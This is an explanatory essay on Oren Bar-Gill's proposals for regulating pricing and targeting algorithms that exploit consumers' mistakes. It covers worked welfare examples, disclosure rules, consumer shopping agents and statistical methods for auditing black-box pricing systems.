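# Oren Bar-Gill's proposals for regulating algorithms that harm consumers

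## The harm that Bar-Gill wants the law to prevent

Oren Bar-Gill is a professor of law and economics at Harvard Law School. Since 2019 he has studied the algorithms that sellers use to set prices and to choose which products each shopper sees, and he has proposed ways for the law to limit the harm they do. *Algorithmic Price Discrimination* (Bar-Gill, 2019) argued that personalised prices hurt buyers most when the buyers overrate the product. *Algorithmic Harm in Consumer Markets* (Bar-Gill, Sunstein and Talgam-Cohen, 2023) extended the argument from prices to products. Cass Sunstein is a Harvard colleague who headed the White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs under President Obama, and Inbal Talgam-Cohen is a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel. Bar-Gill and Sunstein also lead a Law School initiative on AI and the law, according to Harvard Magazine's *Controlling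 AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024). Their book *Algorithmic Harm* (2025) catalogued the uses of algorithms in consumer markets and beyond, and they answered commentators on it in *Algorithmic Harm: A Response to Critics* (2026).

Bar-Gill and colleagues use "algorithmic harm" to mean injury to consumers from algorithms that exploit missing information or behavioural biases, such as unrealistic optimism. In their examples, an algorithm steers people into buying ineffective baldness cures or pointless insurance, or into overpaying for something worth having. They concede that sellers exploited ignorance long before machine learning, but they think algorithms add the power to find the specific gap in an individual's knowledge or judgement. Most earlier work on algorithms and consumers focused on discrimination by race or sex, and they ask regulators to look for algorithmic harm as well.

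### What a buyer will pay, and why

Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would pay for a product. In textbook economics, it depends on the buyer's preferences (how much they benefit from the product) and wealth (which limits what they can offer). Bar-Gill adds misperception, his term for any mistake that changes what a buyer will pay.

His main example has two members of a health club, A and B, who have the same budget, get the same benefit from attending, and will each go no more than once a month. A knows how rarely she will go, but B believes he will go at least once a week, so he is willing to pay more for membership. If each visit is worth, say, $20, membership is worth at most $20 a month to either of them, but B is willing to pay about $80. Bar-Gill cites a 2006 study by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier, *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, as evidence that real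 gym members make this error.

Mistakes about price have the same effect as mistakes about value. Bar-Gill imagines a credit card with a $50 annual fee and a $25 late fee, offered to a consumer who would get $60 of benefit from it. She will pay late twice, so the card will cost her $100 and she should refuse it. If she expects never to pay late, the card seems to cost $50 and she takes it.

How much personalised pricing harms a buyer depends partly on wealth, which Bar-Gill discusses mostly in footnotes. A buyer who would get $100 of benefit from a product but can afford only $60 still gains when the seller charges the most he is willing to pay. If richer people are generally willing to pay more, personalised prices also shift some of the burden from poor buyers to rich ones. That advantage shrinks when buyers overestimate a product's benefit, because poorer buyers then pay for their mistakes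 too.

### Sophisticated and unsophisticated markets

The authors sort markets by how likely buyers are to make such mistakes. In a sophisticated market, most buyers have the information they need and the capacity to use it well. In an unsophisticated market, most buyers lack information or have biases that distort their choices. The book calls these "S" and "U" markets, and the 2023 article called them PI-PR (perfectly informed and perfectly rational) and II-IR (imperfectly informed or imperfectly rational). The authors conclude in both works that treating buyers differently is generally beneficial in sophisticated markets and often harmful in unsophisticated ones.

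Whether personalised pricing is "beneficial" depends on whose gains are counted. Even in a sophisticated market, it can leave buyers worse off while raising the combined gains of buyers and sellers.

### The argument from willingness to pay

A seller using a pricing algorithm earns most by charging each buyer just below the most that buyer would pay. Bar-Gill points out that the seller can estimate this maximum without separating the buyer's preferences from their mistakes, using clues such as location, device and purchase history (the basis of behaviour-based pricing). B's optimism about the gym therefore raises B's price in the same way that another member's love of exercise raises theirs.

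Bar-Gill's evidence for this premise is stronger on price differences between shoppers than on sellers' interest in shoppers' mistakes. He cites a 2014 study by Aniko Hannak and co-authors, which examined data from 300 people visiting 16 shopping sites and found personalisation on nine of them, with price differences that sometimes ran to hundreds of dollars. For sellers' interest in mistakes, he has only hints, from trade-press talk of a consumer's "frame of mind" and reports that Facebook and Google were building tools to assess personality from people's writing. But the premise does not depend on sellers' intent, since an algorithm trained on what people pay will pick up their errors anyway.

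Charging for real preferences raises total welfare but hurts consumers. A monopolist with a single price sets it well above the cost of production and so loses customers who would have paid more than that cost. Economists call the value lost from these missed sales "deadweight loss". A seller who can set a price for each buyer serves those people too, so total welfare rises, but buyers get none of the increase. Under perfect price discrimination, each buyer pays exactly their willingness to pay, so consumer surplus, meaning what the product is really worth to its buyers minus what they pay, falls to zero. Whether this outcome is better overall depends on how much weight one gives to distribution, unless taxes and transfers can correct the distribution.

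Charging people more because they overestimate a product's benefits is worse on both counts. Buyers pay for benefits they will never receive, so they lose from the purchase instead of breaking even. The lower personalised prices also lead some people to buy a product that is worth less to them than it costs to make, which wastes resources.

### A worked example

Bar-Gill makes this argument with graphs, but the numbers in this example are our own. A monopolist spends $40 to make each unit of a product and faces 100 buyers. The product's true value to these buyers is spread evenly from $0 to $100.

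| Buyers' estimate of value | Pricing | Buyers served | Consumer surplus | Seller's profit | Total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate | Single price of $70 | 30 | $450 | $900 | $1,350 |
| Accurate | Perfect price discrimination | 60 | $0 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| $30 too high | Single price of $85 | 45 | −$337.50 | $2,025 | $1,687.50 |
| $30 too high | Perfect price discrimination | 90 | −$2,700 | $4,050 | $1,350 |

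If buyers are accurate, 100 − *p* of them buy at a single price *p*, and the seller's profit of (*p* − 40)(100 − *p*) is highest when *p* is $70. The 30 people who buy at that price value the product at $85 on average, so they gain an average of $15 each, or $450 in all. With personalised prices, the seller serves all 60 people who value the product above its $40 cost and keeps the whole $1,800 gain.

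If every buyer now overestimates the product's value by $30, demand becomes 130 − *p* and the best single price rises to $85. The 45 buyers have true values from $55 to $100, an average of $77.50, so they lose $7.50 each on average, although the 15 who value the product above $85 still gain. Total welfare is nevertheless higher than it was with accurate buyers and a single price. Bar-Gill notes this odd result, which occurs because inflated demand offsets some of the monopolist's tendency to sell too little.

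Personalised prices remove that consolation. Everyone with a true value above $10 now believes the product is worth more than $40, so 90 people buy, and each pays $30 more than the product is truly worth to them, which adds up to the loss of $2,700. Of this, $450 is waste from 30 sales to people for whom the product is truly worth less than it costs to make. The other $2,250 is a transfer to the seller. Capping each buyer's price at their true value, one of the possible remedies Bar-Gill raises, would prevent both the waste and the transfer.

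In this market, price discrimination raises total welfare if buyers overestimate by less than $20 and lowers it if they overestimate by more. With a $10 overestimate, total welfare rises from $1,487.50 to $1,750, while consumer surplus falls from $262.50 to −$700. Bar-Gill likewise writes that price discrimination with overestimation hurts consumers more and "may either increase or decrease efficiency". His case is stronger on harm to buyers than on total welfare, and someone who cares only about total welfare would need to know how large the mistakes are before agreeing to intervene.

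### Where the argument weakens

Sellers need some market power to charge different prices for the same thing, and Bar-Gill assumes a monopoly to keep the exposition simple. If competition instead pushed the price in the example down to $40, the same 90 people would buy and the same $450 would be wasted, but buyers would have a surplus of $1,350 instead of the $2,700 loss they suffer under the discriminating monopolist. Competition would therefore remove most of the harm to buyers without stopping the mistaken purchases. Most real markets fall between these extremes. *Consumer Misperception in a Hotelling Model* (Bar-Gill 2019) examines one such case, in which two firms sell differentiated products. It distinguishes a common misperception, which leads buyers to overrate both firms' products alike, from a relative one.

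Resale and resentment also limit personalised pricing. It fails if people who pay low prices can resell to people who face high ones, so it suits services and perishable goods better than durable ones. Buyers who discover that a neighbour paid much less may also shop elsewhere. Bar-Gill doubts that resentment is a strong limit, since airlines have long charged very different fares for identical seats without much protest.

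Whether buyers overestimate or underestimate a product matters more than any of this. When they underestimate it, as Bar-Gill thinks they probably do with health insurance because they expect too little illness, personalised prices always raise total welfare in his model and may also help consumers. If everyone in the example undervalues the product by $30, moving from a single price to perfect price discrimination raises consumer surplus from $562.50 to $900, because more people buy something that is worth more than they think. If they undervalue it by $10, consumer surplus falls from $562.50 to $500. Bar-Gill concludes that intervention is less necessary in such markets.

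So the case for regulation relies on Bar-Gill's claim that overestimation is the more common error. He supports it with examples (gyms, food labels, credit cards, phone plans, mortgages) and an argument from incentives. Sellers profit when buyers expect too much, so they encourage that error and correct the opposite one. The presumption is reasonable, but it is not based on measurement. He also concedes that a rival may find it worthwhile to educate a seller's customers, and that when all sellers try to inflate demand, their efforts will cancel out on average because budgets are finite.

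The flat $30 error in the example is also a simplification. Bar-Gill's appendix considers two gym members who both overestimate their visits by 50%. One overvalues membership by $500, and the other, who goes twice as often, overvalues it by $1,000. When errors grow with true value in this way, buyers as a group lose more. If the product is also cheap to make, there is less waste, because the people who are close to undecided about buying are only slightly wrong about its value. The pattern reverses if rich buyers value the product most and pay advisers to correct their mistakes.

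### Products as well as prices

Algorithms also decide which products to offer to different buyers, a practice called quality discrimination or targeting, and the same division applies to it. Matching people to products that suit them is one of the chief benefits of personalisation, but Bar-Gill counts a match as efficient only when the buyer really needs or wants the product, not when she mistakenly thinks she does. A seller that can identify the men most hopeful about a baldness cure, for example, can sell it to them without having to persuade anyone else. Bar-Gill and Sunstein (2025), in *Consumer Misperceptions and Product Differentiation*, examined the effects of growing product variety, which AI often helps to create. They found that variety generally raises welfare when buyers are informed and rational, but might reduce it when they are not. As with prices, the effect depends on the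 direction of the error, and overestimating the benefits of some products can cause significant losses. The paper also studies when sellers gain by promoting a misperception and when they gain by combating it.

### Is the division into two markets too coarse?

Akin Akinbusoye, an IT project manager, reviewed the book for CEME in *'Algorithmic Harm' by Oren Bar-Gill and Cass Sunstein*. He thinks the sophisticated consumer may be a less stable category than the book allows. He argues that an engineer, a product manager and a marketing executive understand AI to different degrees, and that someone who is sophisticated about one use of algorithms may be naive about another.

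Bar-Gill and colleagues had already conceded much of this in 2023, when they wrote that the two markets are "theoretical archetypes" on a continuum and that real markets mix better and worse informed buyers. The book adds, as Akinbusoye acknowledges, that its labels refer to the likelihood of mistakes and not to fixed types of person, so an engineer can be a sophisticated buyer of laptops and an unsophisticated buyer of mortgages. The theory still works with these qualifications, because it needs only that mistakes vary in size. But they make regulators' job harder. As the $20 break-even point in the example shows, two markets can both be "unsophisticated" and still call for different treatment if the aim is total welfare.

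Akinbusoye's other objection is harder to accommodate. He observes that people also buy because of emergencies or sudden changes in income, which do not fit neatly into either category. A stranded traveller who pays triple for the last hotel room may have made no mistake. On Bar-Gill's definitions, the hotel has charged her for a real preference, so this is one of the less troubling kinds of price discrimination, although many people would see it as exploitation.

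## Disclosure, its limits and software that works for the buyer

If buyers lose money because they misjudge a product, the mildest remedy is to correct the mistake and leave prices alone. Bar-Gill and his co-authors propose telling all buyers more about the product, telling each buyer what the product is worth to them, and telling people how the seller's algorithm works. In *Q&A with Dr. Cass Sunstein on new book "Algorithmic Harm"*, an interview for CHIBE, a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Sunstein treated consumer information and algorithmic transparency as separate reforms. He said information helps people "know what they are doing", while transparency helps them "know what algorithms are doing".

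### Facts about the product

Under an ordinary disclosure rule, the seller gives every buyer the same facts. Bar-Gill wants regulators to choose those facts with buyers' usual mistakes in mind. Gym customers already know the monthly fee, but B, the optimist in the earlier example, overestimates how often he will go, so the useful fact is how often members attend. If the gym had to state that its typical member comes once a month, and B thought himself typical, the most he would pay would fall from about $80 to $20.

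But an optimist may well assume that the average describes other people. The average also misleads the member who does come eight times a month, for whom membership is worth $160.

When prices are personalised, buyers who understand a disclosure no longer protect those who ignore it. Suppose all 100 buyers overestimate the product's value by $30, as in the earlier example, and a disclosure fully corrects the error for half of them while the rest never read it. A seller who charges everyone the same price would lower it from $85 to $77.50, which also helps the non-readers. A seller who sets a price for each buyer would charge the informed half less and keep overcharging the rest. Buyers' total loss would then fall from $2,700 to $1,350, and the non-readers would bear all of the remaining loss.

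If everyone read the disclosure but corrected only half of their error, the loss would fall further, to $1,125. In this market, that is slightly better than having half of the buyers understand the disclosure fully. Even a perfect disclosure would only let buyers break even, as accurate buyers do under perfect price discrimination.

### What the product is worth to one buyer

In his 2019 essay, Bar-Gill suggested that sellers who personalize prices should have to personalize disclosure too, by telling each buyer how much that buyer stands to gain from the product. The buyer could then see how much of their willingness to pay rests on a mistake and avoid overpaying.

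Bar-Gill doubts that sellers know, or could easily learn, how much of a buyer's willingness to pay comes from a mistake, since they have little incentive to find out.

This gap is more serious for some kinds of mistake than for others. The bank in the credit card example does not need to know how much the consumer benefits from the card, because it can tell her that the card cost her $100 last year and she can compare the two herself. A gym can count B's visits but does not know what each one is worth to him. The seller of a baldness cure may know very little about what it will do for a particular customer. So personalised disclosure looks most practical for existing customers who misjudge their own costs or use, and much less practical for first-time buyers. A seller that had to estimate value would also profit from estimating too high, so someone would have to check its figures.

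### Evidence from credit cards

The best-known case against relying on disclosure is *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider. They argue that mandated disclosure generally fails because people face far more disclosures than they could read and often lack the knowledge to use them. Bar-Gill cites the book in a footnote to his proposal but does not respond to its argument there.

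The US Credit CARD Act of 2009 used both disclosure and direct limits on charges, so the two can be compared. It restricted late fees and over-limit fees. It also required monthly statements to show the monthly payment needed to clear the balance in 36 months, and how much interest this would save compared with making minimum payments. Sumit Agarwal, Souphala Chomsisengphet, Neale Mahoney and Johannes Stroebel studied both rules in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (2015), using data on 160 million card accounts. They compared changes on consumer cards, which the Act covered, with changes on small-business cards, which it did not.

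The fee limits reduced borrowing costs by an annualised 1.6% of average daily balances, and by more than 5.3% for customers with credit scores below 660. The researchers found no sign that banks raised interest charges or cut lending to compensate, and they estimated the total saving at $11.9 billion a year. The disclosure had far less effect, raising the share of accounts paying the 36-month amount by less than one percentage point, with no detectable change in overall payments.

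These results assume that consumer and business cards would otherwise have followed similar trends after the financial crisis. They still count against Bar-Gill's softer remedy, because the repayment notice was already personalised, using figures the bank calculated from the customer's own balance. However, the notice reached people after they had borrowed, and it concerned how fast to repay, not whether the card was worth having. A warning before purchase might work better, but this study gives little reason to expect a large effect.

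### How the algorithm works

The third proposal is to disclose the algorithm itself to buyers, regulators and the public. This is simplest for a white-box algorithm, which follows rules that its programmer set. The 2023 article gives the hypothetical example of a lender whose algorithm searches for short-sighted borrowers and offers them low introductory prices and high later ones.

Suppose the lender's ordinary loan carries charges of $20 a month for a year, or $240. The special offer costs nothing for three months and $30 a month for the next nine, or $270. A borrower who gives charges after the third month only half their weight will think the ordinary loan costs $150 and the special offer $135, and will choose the special offer even though it is more expensive.

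Product disclosure would give this borrower the two totals. Disclosing the algorithm would show that the lender made the offer because its software had classed the borrower as short-sighted. Few borrowers would read the code, but a regulator or journalist could, and would then have evidence of a practice that they could not detect from a single loan offer. A black-box algorithm has no readable rule for classing borrowers, so the authors propose other ways of examining it, which the next section covers.

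In his 2019 essay, Bar-Gill also mentioned the simpler option of making sellers disclose the lowest price at which they recently sold the product. Buyers could then see whether they were paying more than someone else, and might object, though they would not learn how the algorithm works.

### When buying today raises the price tomorrow

Disclosure should be most useful where buyers can act on it, as they can with behaviour-based pricing. If a seller raises prices for people who bought before and lowers them for people who refused, a buyer who knows this can refuse an offer to get a lower price later.

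The 2023 article illustrates this with a monopolist who sells a product in two periods. The product costs nothing to make, and buyers' values are spread evenly from $0 to $100. A seller who ignores purchase history charges $50 each time. With 100 buyers, the 50 who value the product most buy it and gain an average of $25 each per period. The average surplus across all 100 buyers is therefore $25 over the two periods.

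In the next case, the seller uses purchase history and buyers don't know it. If the early price is *p*, everyone who buys has shown that they value the product at *p* or more, so the seller can charge them *p* again. Those who refused value it at less than *p*, and the most profitable price for them is *p*/2. Total profit is therefore 2*p*(100 − *p*) + *p*²/4, which is highest when *p* is about $57.14. Average surplus falls to about $22.45.

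The last row of the table applies the same assumptions to buyers who foresee the later prices, and is not from the article. All surplus and profit figures are averages per potential buyer over both periods, including people who never buy.

| Use of purchase history | Early price | Later price after buying | Later price after refusing | Consumer surplus | Seller's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
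| None | $50 | $50 | $50 | $25.00 | $50.00 |
| Yes, buyers unaware | $57.14 | $57.14 | $28.57 | $22.45 | $57.14 |
| Yes, buyers aware | $30 | $60 | $30 | $32.50 | $45.00 |

Some unaware buyers gain. Those who value the product between $28.57 and $57.14 are better off because they eventually get a price below $50, while those who value it above $57.14 pay about $7 more each time. According to CEME's review, the 2025 book makes a similar point, that people with a lower willingness to pay, who are likely to be poorer, may benefit from behaviour-based pricing.

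When buyers know that the seller uses their purchase history to set prices, those who value the product between $30 and $60 pass up an early price below their value, because buying would double the price they face later. The seller has to cut the early price to $30 to persuade even the keenest buyers to buy early and reveal that they value the product highly, and it earns less than if it had ignored purchase history. The seller would therefore promise to ignore purchase history if it could make buyers believe the promise. Awareness also prevents some worthwhile early purchases, so the combined gains of buyers and seller are about $2 lower per buyer than when buyers are unaware.

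Ben-Shahar is less confident that buyers would benefit. In *Can Consumers Roar Back?* (2025), a Jotwell review of later work on this question, he warned that disclosure could lead sellers to raise their early prices. The early price falls in the example above, so the seller's reaction evidently depends on the market.

### Do people actually hold back?

The work that Ben-Shahar reviewed includes an experiment that Haggai Porat, then a doctoral candidate at Harvard Law School, reports in *Bargaining with Algorithms* (2024). Porat offered online participants a $10 Walmart gift card in up to four rounds, with a new $10 to spend in each. The first price was $7. It rose by $1 after each purchase and fell by $1 after each refusal. Participants received a flat fee of $1.70 and a one-in-ten chance of also receiving the outcome of one randomly chosen round, so they had a reason to treat every round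 as real.

Buyers could gain more by holding back. Someone who valued the card at $9.50 and bought whenever the price was lower would buy at $7, $8 and $9, for a total gain of $4.50. If they refused twice and then bought at $5 and $6, they would gain $8.

Porat told all participants that an algorithm would set the price, which might vary between rounds. One group also learned that their own purchase decisions could change later prices. Two more groups received this information and a right, either to stop the seller from collecting data on a purchase decision or to have the data deleted afterwards.

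Porat found clear evidence that some participants refused purchases they would otherwise have made in order to get a lower price later, and weaker evidence that they sometimes refused a card priced below its value to them. Both effects were stronger among people who knew their decisions mattered. Participants with data rights used them tactically, hiding their purchases and leaving their refusals visible. Deleting data seemed to work somewhat better for them than blocking its collection, though Porat calls that evidence only suggestive.

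The setting was unusually easy for buyers because the price moved by a whole dollar after every decision and everyone knew roughly what a $10 gift card was worth. Ben-Shahar asks whether people would do the same with Uber, Amazon or United Airlines. The data rights also worked partly because Porat's algorithm left the price unchanged when someone withheld data. A real seller might guess that a customer who deletes a record has bought something, and raise the price anyway.

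Porat's results also concern a different problem from Bar-Gill's main one. Someone who knows how the algorithm works can get a cheaper gym membership by waiting and still misjudge how often they will go.

### Disclosure rules in New York and the EU

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect in November 2025, after a federal judge dismissed a free-speech challenge from the National Retail Federation. Covered businesses must display the notice "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data" beside a personalised price. The state attorney general can seek up to $1,000 per violation. Interest in such rules extends beyond New York, and the Future of Privacy Forum's report *Data Driven Pricing The Price is Right* (2026) has an appendix on US legislation about data-driven pricing in 2026.

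The EU has had a similar requirement since May 2022. Under the amended Consumer Rights Directive, traders must tell consumers before an online or other distance sale if they used automated decision-making to personalise the price.

Neither the New York notice nor the EU notice has to state whether the buyer is paying more than other people, or which data affected the price. In Porat's experiment, everyone already knew that an algorithm set the price, and participants responded more strongly when they learned that their own purchases could change it. The notices need not include that detail, so they may produce less of this bargaining than the experiment suggests.

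The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can require more. Article 13 applies when a company collects data from the person, article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere, and article 15 when the person asks for access. All three require "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and about the significance and likely consequences of those decisions. In a 2025 credit-scoring case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must explain in an understandable way how it used the person's data, and that handing over a formula is not enough.

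This comes closer to what Bar-Gill and his co-authors mean by algorithmic transparency, but the duty clearly applies only to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A refused loan can qualify, but it is much more doubtful that a slightly higher price for shoes does. None of these rules requires the seller to tell buyers what the product is worth to them, the information that would correct an overestimate.

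### Software that works for the buyer

Buyers could also use their own algorithms. A consumer-side algorithm might compare prices, read the terms of a contract or make the purchase itself. It could also hold back purchases to bring a price down, so the buyer wouldn't need the patience that Porat's participants showed. Ben-Shahar expects such agents to make mandated disclosure redundant. He adds that privacy rules might backfire, since an agent works best when it has a lot of information about the buyer.

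Bar-Gill and colleagues are less hopeful because they think "structural asymmetries" between sellers and consumers will keep these tools from removing the harm. Part of the difficulty is that buyers may ask the software for something they don't need. If B tells a shopping agent to find him a gym, it may find the cheapest one in town and still sign him up for a membership he will hardly use. Like competition in the earlier example, the agent lowers the price he pays without correcting his mistake.

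Sellers can also shut the tools out. Rory Van Loo, a legal scholar at the Wharton School, describes in *Consumer Agents* (2026) how businesses have used lawsuits and technical barriers to do this. Amazon, for example, has blocked shopping agents from Perplexity and ChatGPT. Van Loo traces the problem to the 1930s, when Congress strengthened the unions that helped workers and put duties on the advisers who helped investors. Consumer law provided only for policing sellers directly. He thinks such policing cannot keep up with the countless ways sellers get people to overpay, such as fees that appear late in checkout, unless government treats much of the private sector like regulated utilities.

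His alternative is to make sure that helpful tools can get the data they need. California's 2018 privacy law, for example, required businesses to give consumers their data in a machine-readable form that they could pass to someone else. A price-comparison tool would also need sellers' prices, but an agent could use a customer's own records to correct mistakes about how much they use a product. With B's attendance history, an agent that has no membership to sell could give him Bar-Gill's personalised disclosure, telling him that he went to the gym once last month and that his membership was worth $20.

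One criticism of this approach that Van Loo lists is the limited evidence that it works. He also warns that people may trust such agents too much or be unable to judge their work, and he suggests that some agents should owe their users a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the user's interests first. Without that duty, an agent that earned a commission on each gym membership would have little more reason than the gym to tell B that he will rarely go.

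## Auditing algorithms and requiring equal treatment of less informed buyers

When a lender's software learns from past loans how to find short-sighted borrowers, its method is stored as numerical settings that even the programmers cannot interpret, so the lender has no written rule to publish. Bar-Gill and colleagues therefore think that information about a black-box algorithm has to be created before it can be disclosed.

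A regulator could prescribe tests for the seller to run on its own algorithm and report, or it could run the tests itself using the seller's code and data. Self-testing costs the regulator less and protects trade secrets, but a seller could choose data that makes its algorithm look good or test a milder version of its software. Handing over the code makes this harder, but the regulator then needs staff who can run the tests. Self-testing has a precedent in discrimination rules. Huang and Hooker (2026) note in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* that Colorado and New York now require firms to show that their pricing systems do not discriminate against protected groups.

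Outsiders can detect price differences without the seller's help. In September 2025, two advocacy groups and Consumer Reports recruited 437 volunteers to shop on Instacart, the US grocery delivery service. *Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026) describes five controlled experiments in which volunteers chose the same products from the same store at the same time and took screenshots of the prices. About 74% of the grocery items had more than one price, according to Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025). Cart totals varied by 7% on average, but the researchers could not establish how Instacart decided who saw which price, according to Gizmodo's *Instacart Charging Customers Different Prices for Same Products, Study Finds*. Random price experiments and deliberate targeting of careless shoppers could produce the same screenshots, so an auditor needs to know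 what the algorithm responds to in order to tell them apart.

### Two ways to simplify a black box

Bar-Gill and his co-authors draw on computer science and economics for two transparency protocols, which identify the buyer characteristics that most affect a black-box algorithm's decisions. Both protocols replace the algorithm with a simpler model that a person can read.

In one protocol, the auditor trains a "student" model to imitate the algorithm. The auditor feeds the algorithm many customer profiles and records the price it sets for each, then trains a decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no questions, to predict those prices from the profiles. Each step of the tree uses the question that best separates high prices from low ones. Suppose that splitting customers by type of phone gives groups with average prices of $115 and $117, while splitting them by whether they have much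 retirement savings gives $109 and $123. The tree will split on savings first, then on the best question within each group. The auditor limits the number of questions to keep the tree readable and tests its predictions on profiles not used in training, because a tree that predicts badly doesn't show how the algorithm sets prices.

The other protocol fits a linear model, in which each characteristic adds a fixed amount to the price or subtracts one. With hundreds of characteristics, such a model would be hardly more readable than the original, so the auditor cuts it down using LASSO, a statistical method that penalises large coefficients. LASSO chooses the coefficients that minimise

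½ × (average squared prediction error) + λ × (sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes),

where the auditor sets λ. A higher λ forces more coefficients to exactly zero. Suppose four unrelated characteristics, measured on a common scale, change the price by $9, $6, $1.50 and $0.80 per standard deviation. If λ is 2, LASSO takes $2 off the first two effects, leaving $7 and $4, and drops the others altogether. The auditor can then re-estimate the model using only the two survivors, which restores their full effects.

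The tree is better at finding combinations of characteristics that affect the price, such as low savings raising it only for people with high incomes. The linear model gives a clearer figure for how much each characteristic affects the price.

### Three tests for exploitation

The simplest test is whether a suspicious characteristic drives prices. One example is low retirement savings, since people who save little may give too little weight to the future. If savings appear near the top of the decision tree or remain in the model after LASSO, the regulator has a reason to look further. This test needs no new data about customers, but its result is ambiguous because people also save little when they earn little.

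In a more direct test, the auditor measures the bias in a sample of customers, adds each customer's score to their profile, and runs the protocol again. The pricing algorithm never had this score, so if the score is one of the best predictors of price, the algorithm is probably picking up the bias through other data.

The last test compares prices directly to see whether biased buyers pay more than similarly situated unbiased ones. The comparison has to allow for differences such as income, because Bar-Gill mainly objects to a buyer paying more "just because I suffered from a greater cognitive bias than you do", as he told Harvard Magazine.

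The second and third tests require the auditor to measure bias. To measure optimism, the auditor could ask gym members how often they will go next month and compare their answers with the gym's attendance records. A similar survey could ask cardholders what they expect to pay in late fees. To measure short-sightedness, the auditor could offer people a choice between $50 today and $55 in a month, and then between $50 in a year and $55 in thirteen months. Someone who takes the $50 in the first choice but waits for the $55 in the second is impatient only when the money is available now, which economists treat as a sign of present bias. The auditor needs to measure bias only in a sample large enough to compare prices.

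All three tests can also examine targeting. The auditor would replace the price with, for example, the chance that the algorithm shows someone an advertisement for a baldness cure.

### A worked audit

This example of the third test uses invented figures. A regulator surveys a seller's customers, classifies each one as biased or unbiased, and matches their survey answers to the prices they received.

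| Buyers | Price on low income | Price on high income | Share with high income | Average price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbiased | $100 | $120 | 30% | $106 |
| Biased | $112 | $132 | 70% | $126 |

Biased buyers pay $20 more on average than unbiased buyers. But they are also more likely to have high incomes, and the algorithm charges everyone with a high income $20 more. At either income level, biased buyers pay $12 more than unbiased buyers, so the remaining $8 comes from the difference in incomes.

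If instead 70% of unbiased buyers and 30% of biased buyers had high incomes, unbiased buyers would pay $114 on average and biased buyers $118. The gap would be only $4, although biased buyers would still pay $12 more than unbiased buyers with the same income. An audit that compared only averages could therefore clear a seller whose algorithm charged buyers more because of their mistakes.

The regulator might also want to know how much of the gap the algorithm caused. Biased buyers may have paid more even before the seller adopted it, perhaps because they were less likely to look for discounts. If the gap at equal income was $4 before and is $12 now, the algorithm added $8. The $8 is the better figure for judging the algorithm, though biased buyers now pay $12 more because of their bias.

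### Problems of measurement

The two protocols can give different results. If low savings and late-night shopping usually go together, the tree may select one and LASSO the other, and small changes in the data may reverse the choice. Matching results are therefore better evidence than either result alone. The third test avoids this problem because it compares prices without identifying which characteristic produced them.

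Comparing what biased and unbiased buyers pay also deals with proxies better than a ban on suspicious inputs would. If a regulator stopped sellers from using data on retirement savings, an algorithm could use overdrafts or shopping hours to set much the same prices. The comparison would still show the price difference between the two groups.

To find the proxy, an auditor can use a method that Huang and Hooker apply to race. The auditor estimates a characteristic's effect on price with and without the protected trait in the model, then compares the two estimates. Suppose the worked audit has equal numbers of biased and unbiased buyers. High income appears to add $24.80 to the price if the model leaves out bias, but only $20 if it includes bias. About a fifth of the apparent income effect was therefore due to bias. Huang and Hooker flag a characteristic when the difference between the estimates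 is statistically significant and larger than 10%, so they would flag income here.

Bias may be harder to tell apart from preference. A person who takes $50 today over a larger sum later may be short-sighted, or may have a bill due tomorrow. Comparing people's forecasts of their own behaviour with what they later do is more reliable than looking for odd choices. Like personalised disclosure, though, it suits gyms and credit cards better than baldness cures.

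Random errors in measuring bias can make an audit too lenient. If the survey misclassifies a random 20% of each group, and the groups are of equal size at each income level, the measured gap in the worked audit falls from $12 to $7.20. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the survey tended to classify buyers who strongly like the product as optimistic, the audit would show a price gap even if the algorithm responded only to taste.

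The choice of controls can decide an audit's result. The gap in the worked audit is $20 with no controls and $12 after controlling for income. A seller could argue for more controls, such as savings, shopping hours and purchase history. But if the algorithm always sets the same price for the same inputs, controlling fully for all of its inputs leaves no gap, however much biased buyers pay. So the regulator has to decide which differences between buyers justify a difference in price, which is a judgement about fairness that the data cannot settle. The regulator can at least make that judgement in advance. Huang and Hooker would have auditors fix the controls, the tolerance and the statistical method before seeing any results.

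They also found a flaw in the statistics that these audits normally use. Ordinary formulas for the margin of error treat whatever the model doesn't explain as random noise. A pricing algorithm usually has no such noise, because the same customer profile always gets the same price. The unexplained part comes from the model's failure to match the algorithm, and it may be larger for some groups than for others.

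Huang and Hooker tested their corrections on car insurance quotes that ProPublica published in 2017, covering 34 Illinois insurers and 923 zip codes. All the quotes were for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with a Toyota Camry. The corrected standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones, so the usual method overstated the precision of the estimates for some companies and understated it for others. After controlling for the state's measure of risk and for whether the zip code was in Chicago, every insurer charged $34 to $158 more a year in zip codes where most residents were not white. The correction mattered most for the proxy test, which showed no significant shift at any company under the usual formula but significant shifts at all 34 under the corrected one. Sixteen of those shifts exceeded the 10% threshold.

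These figures do not prove that the insurers discriminated. The insurance industry disputed ProPublica's measure of risk, and the researchers accept that legitimate factors missing from the data could explain part of the gap. They also studied race rather than bias, and a census can record race at least roughly. But the third test has the same statistical form, so it would need the same corrections.

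### What happens after an audit

Bar-Gill and colleagues want the results to prompt either buyers to respond or regulators to look more closely. They also see the results as possible evidence of liability, which the next section covers.

Instacart shows how publicity can work. It ended its price tests in December 2025 after the findings caused alarm, according to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* credits the investigation, but adds that the decision also followed a series of legislative and regulatory actions, including a proposed federal ban on some individualised pricing. The complaint was also about groceries and easy to understand. A finding that present-biased customers pay $12 more than other customers with the same income would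 probably cause less outrage.

A seller that passes an audit could receive a safe harbour, meaning protection from some kinds of enforcement or liability. This would give sellers a reason to test their algorithms and fix problems early. The definition of a pass would then be very important, because under ordinary significance testing a seller can pass by supplying too little data to detect a problem.

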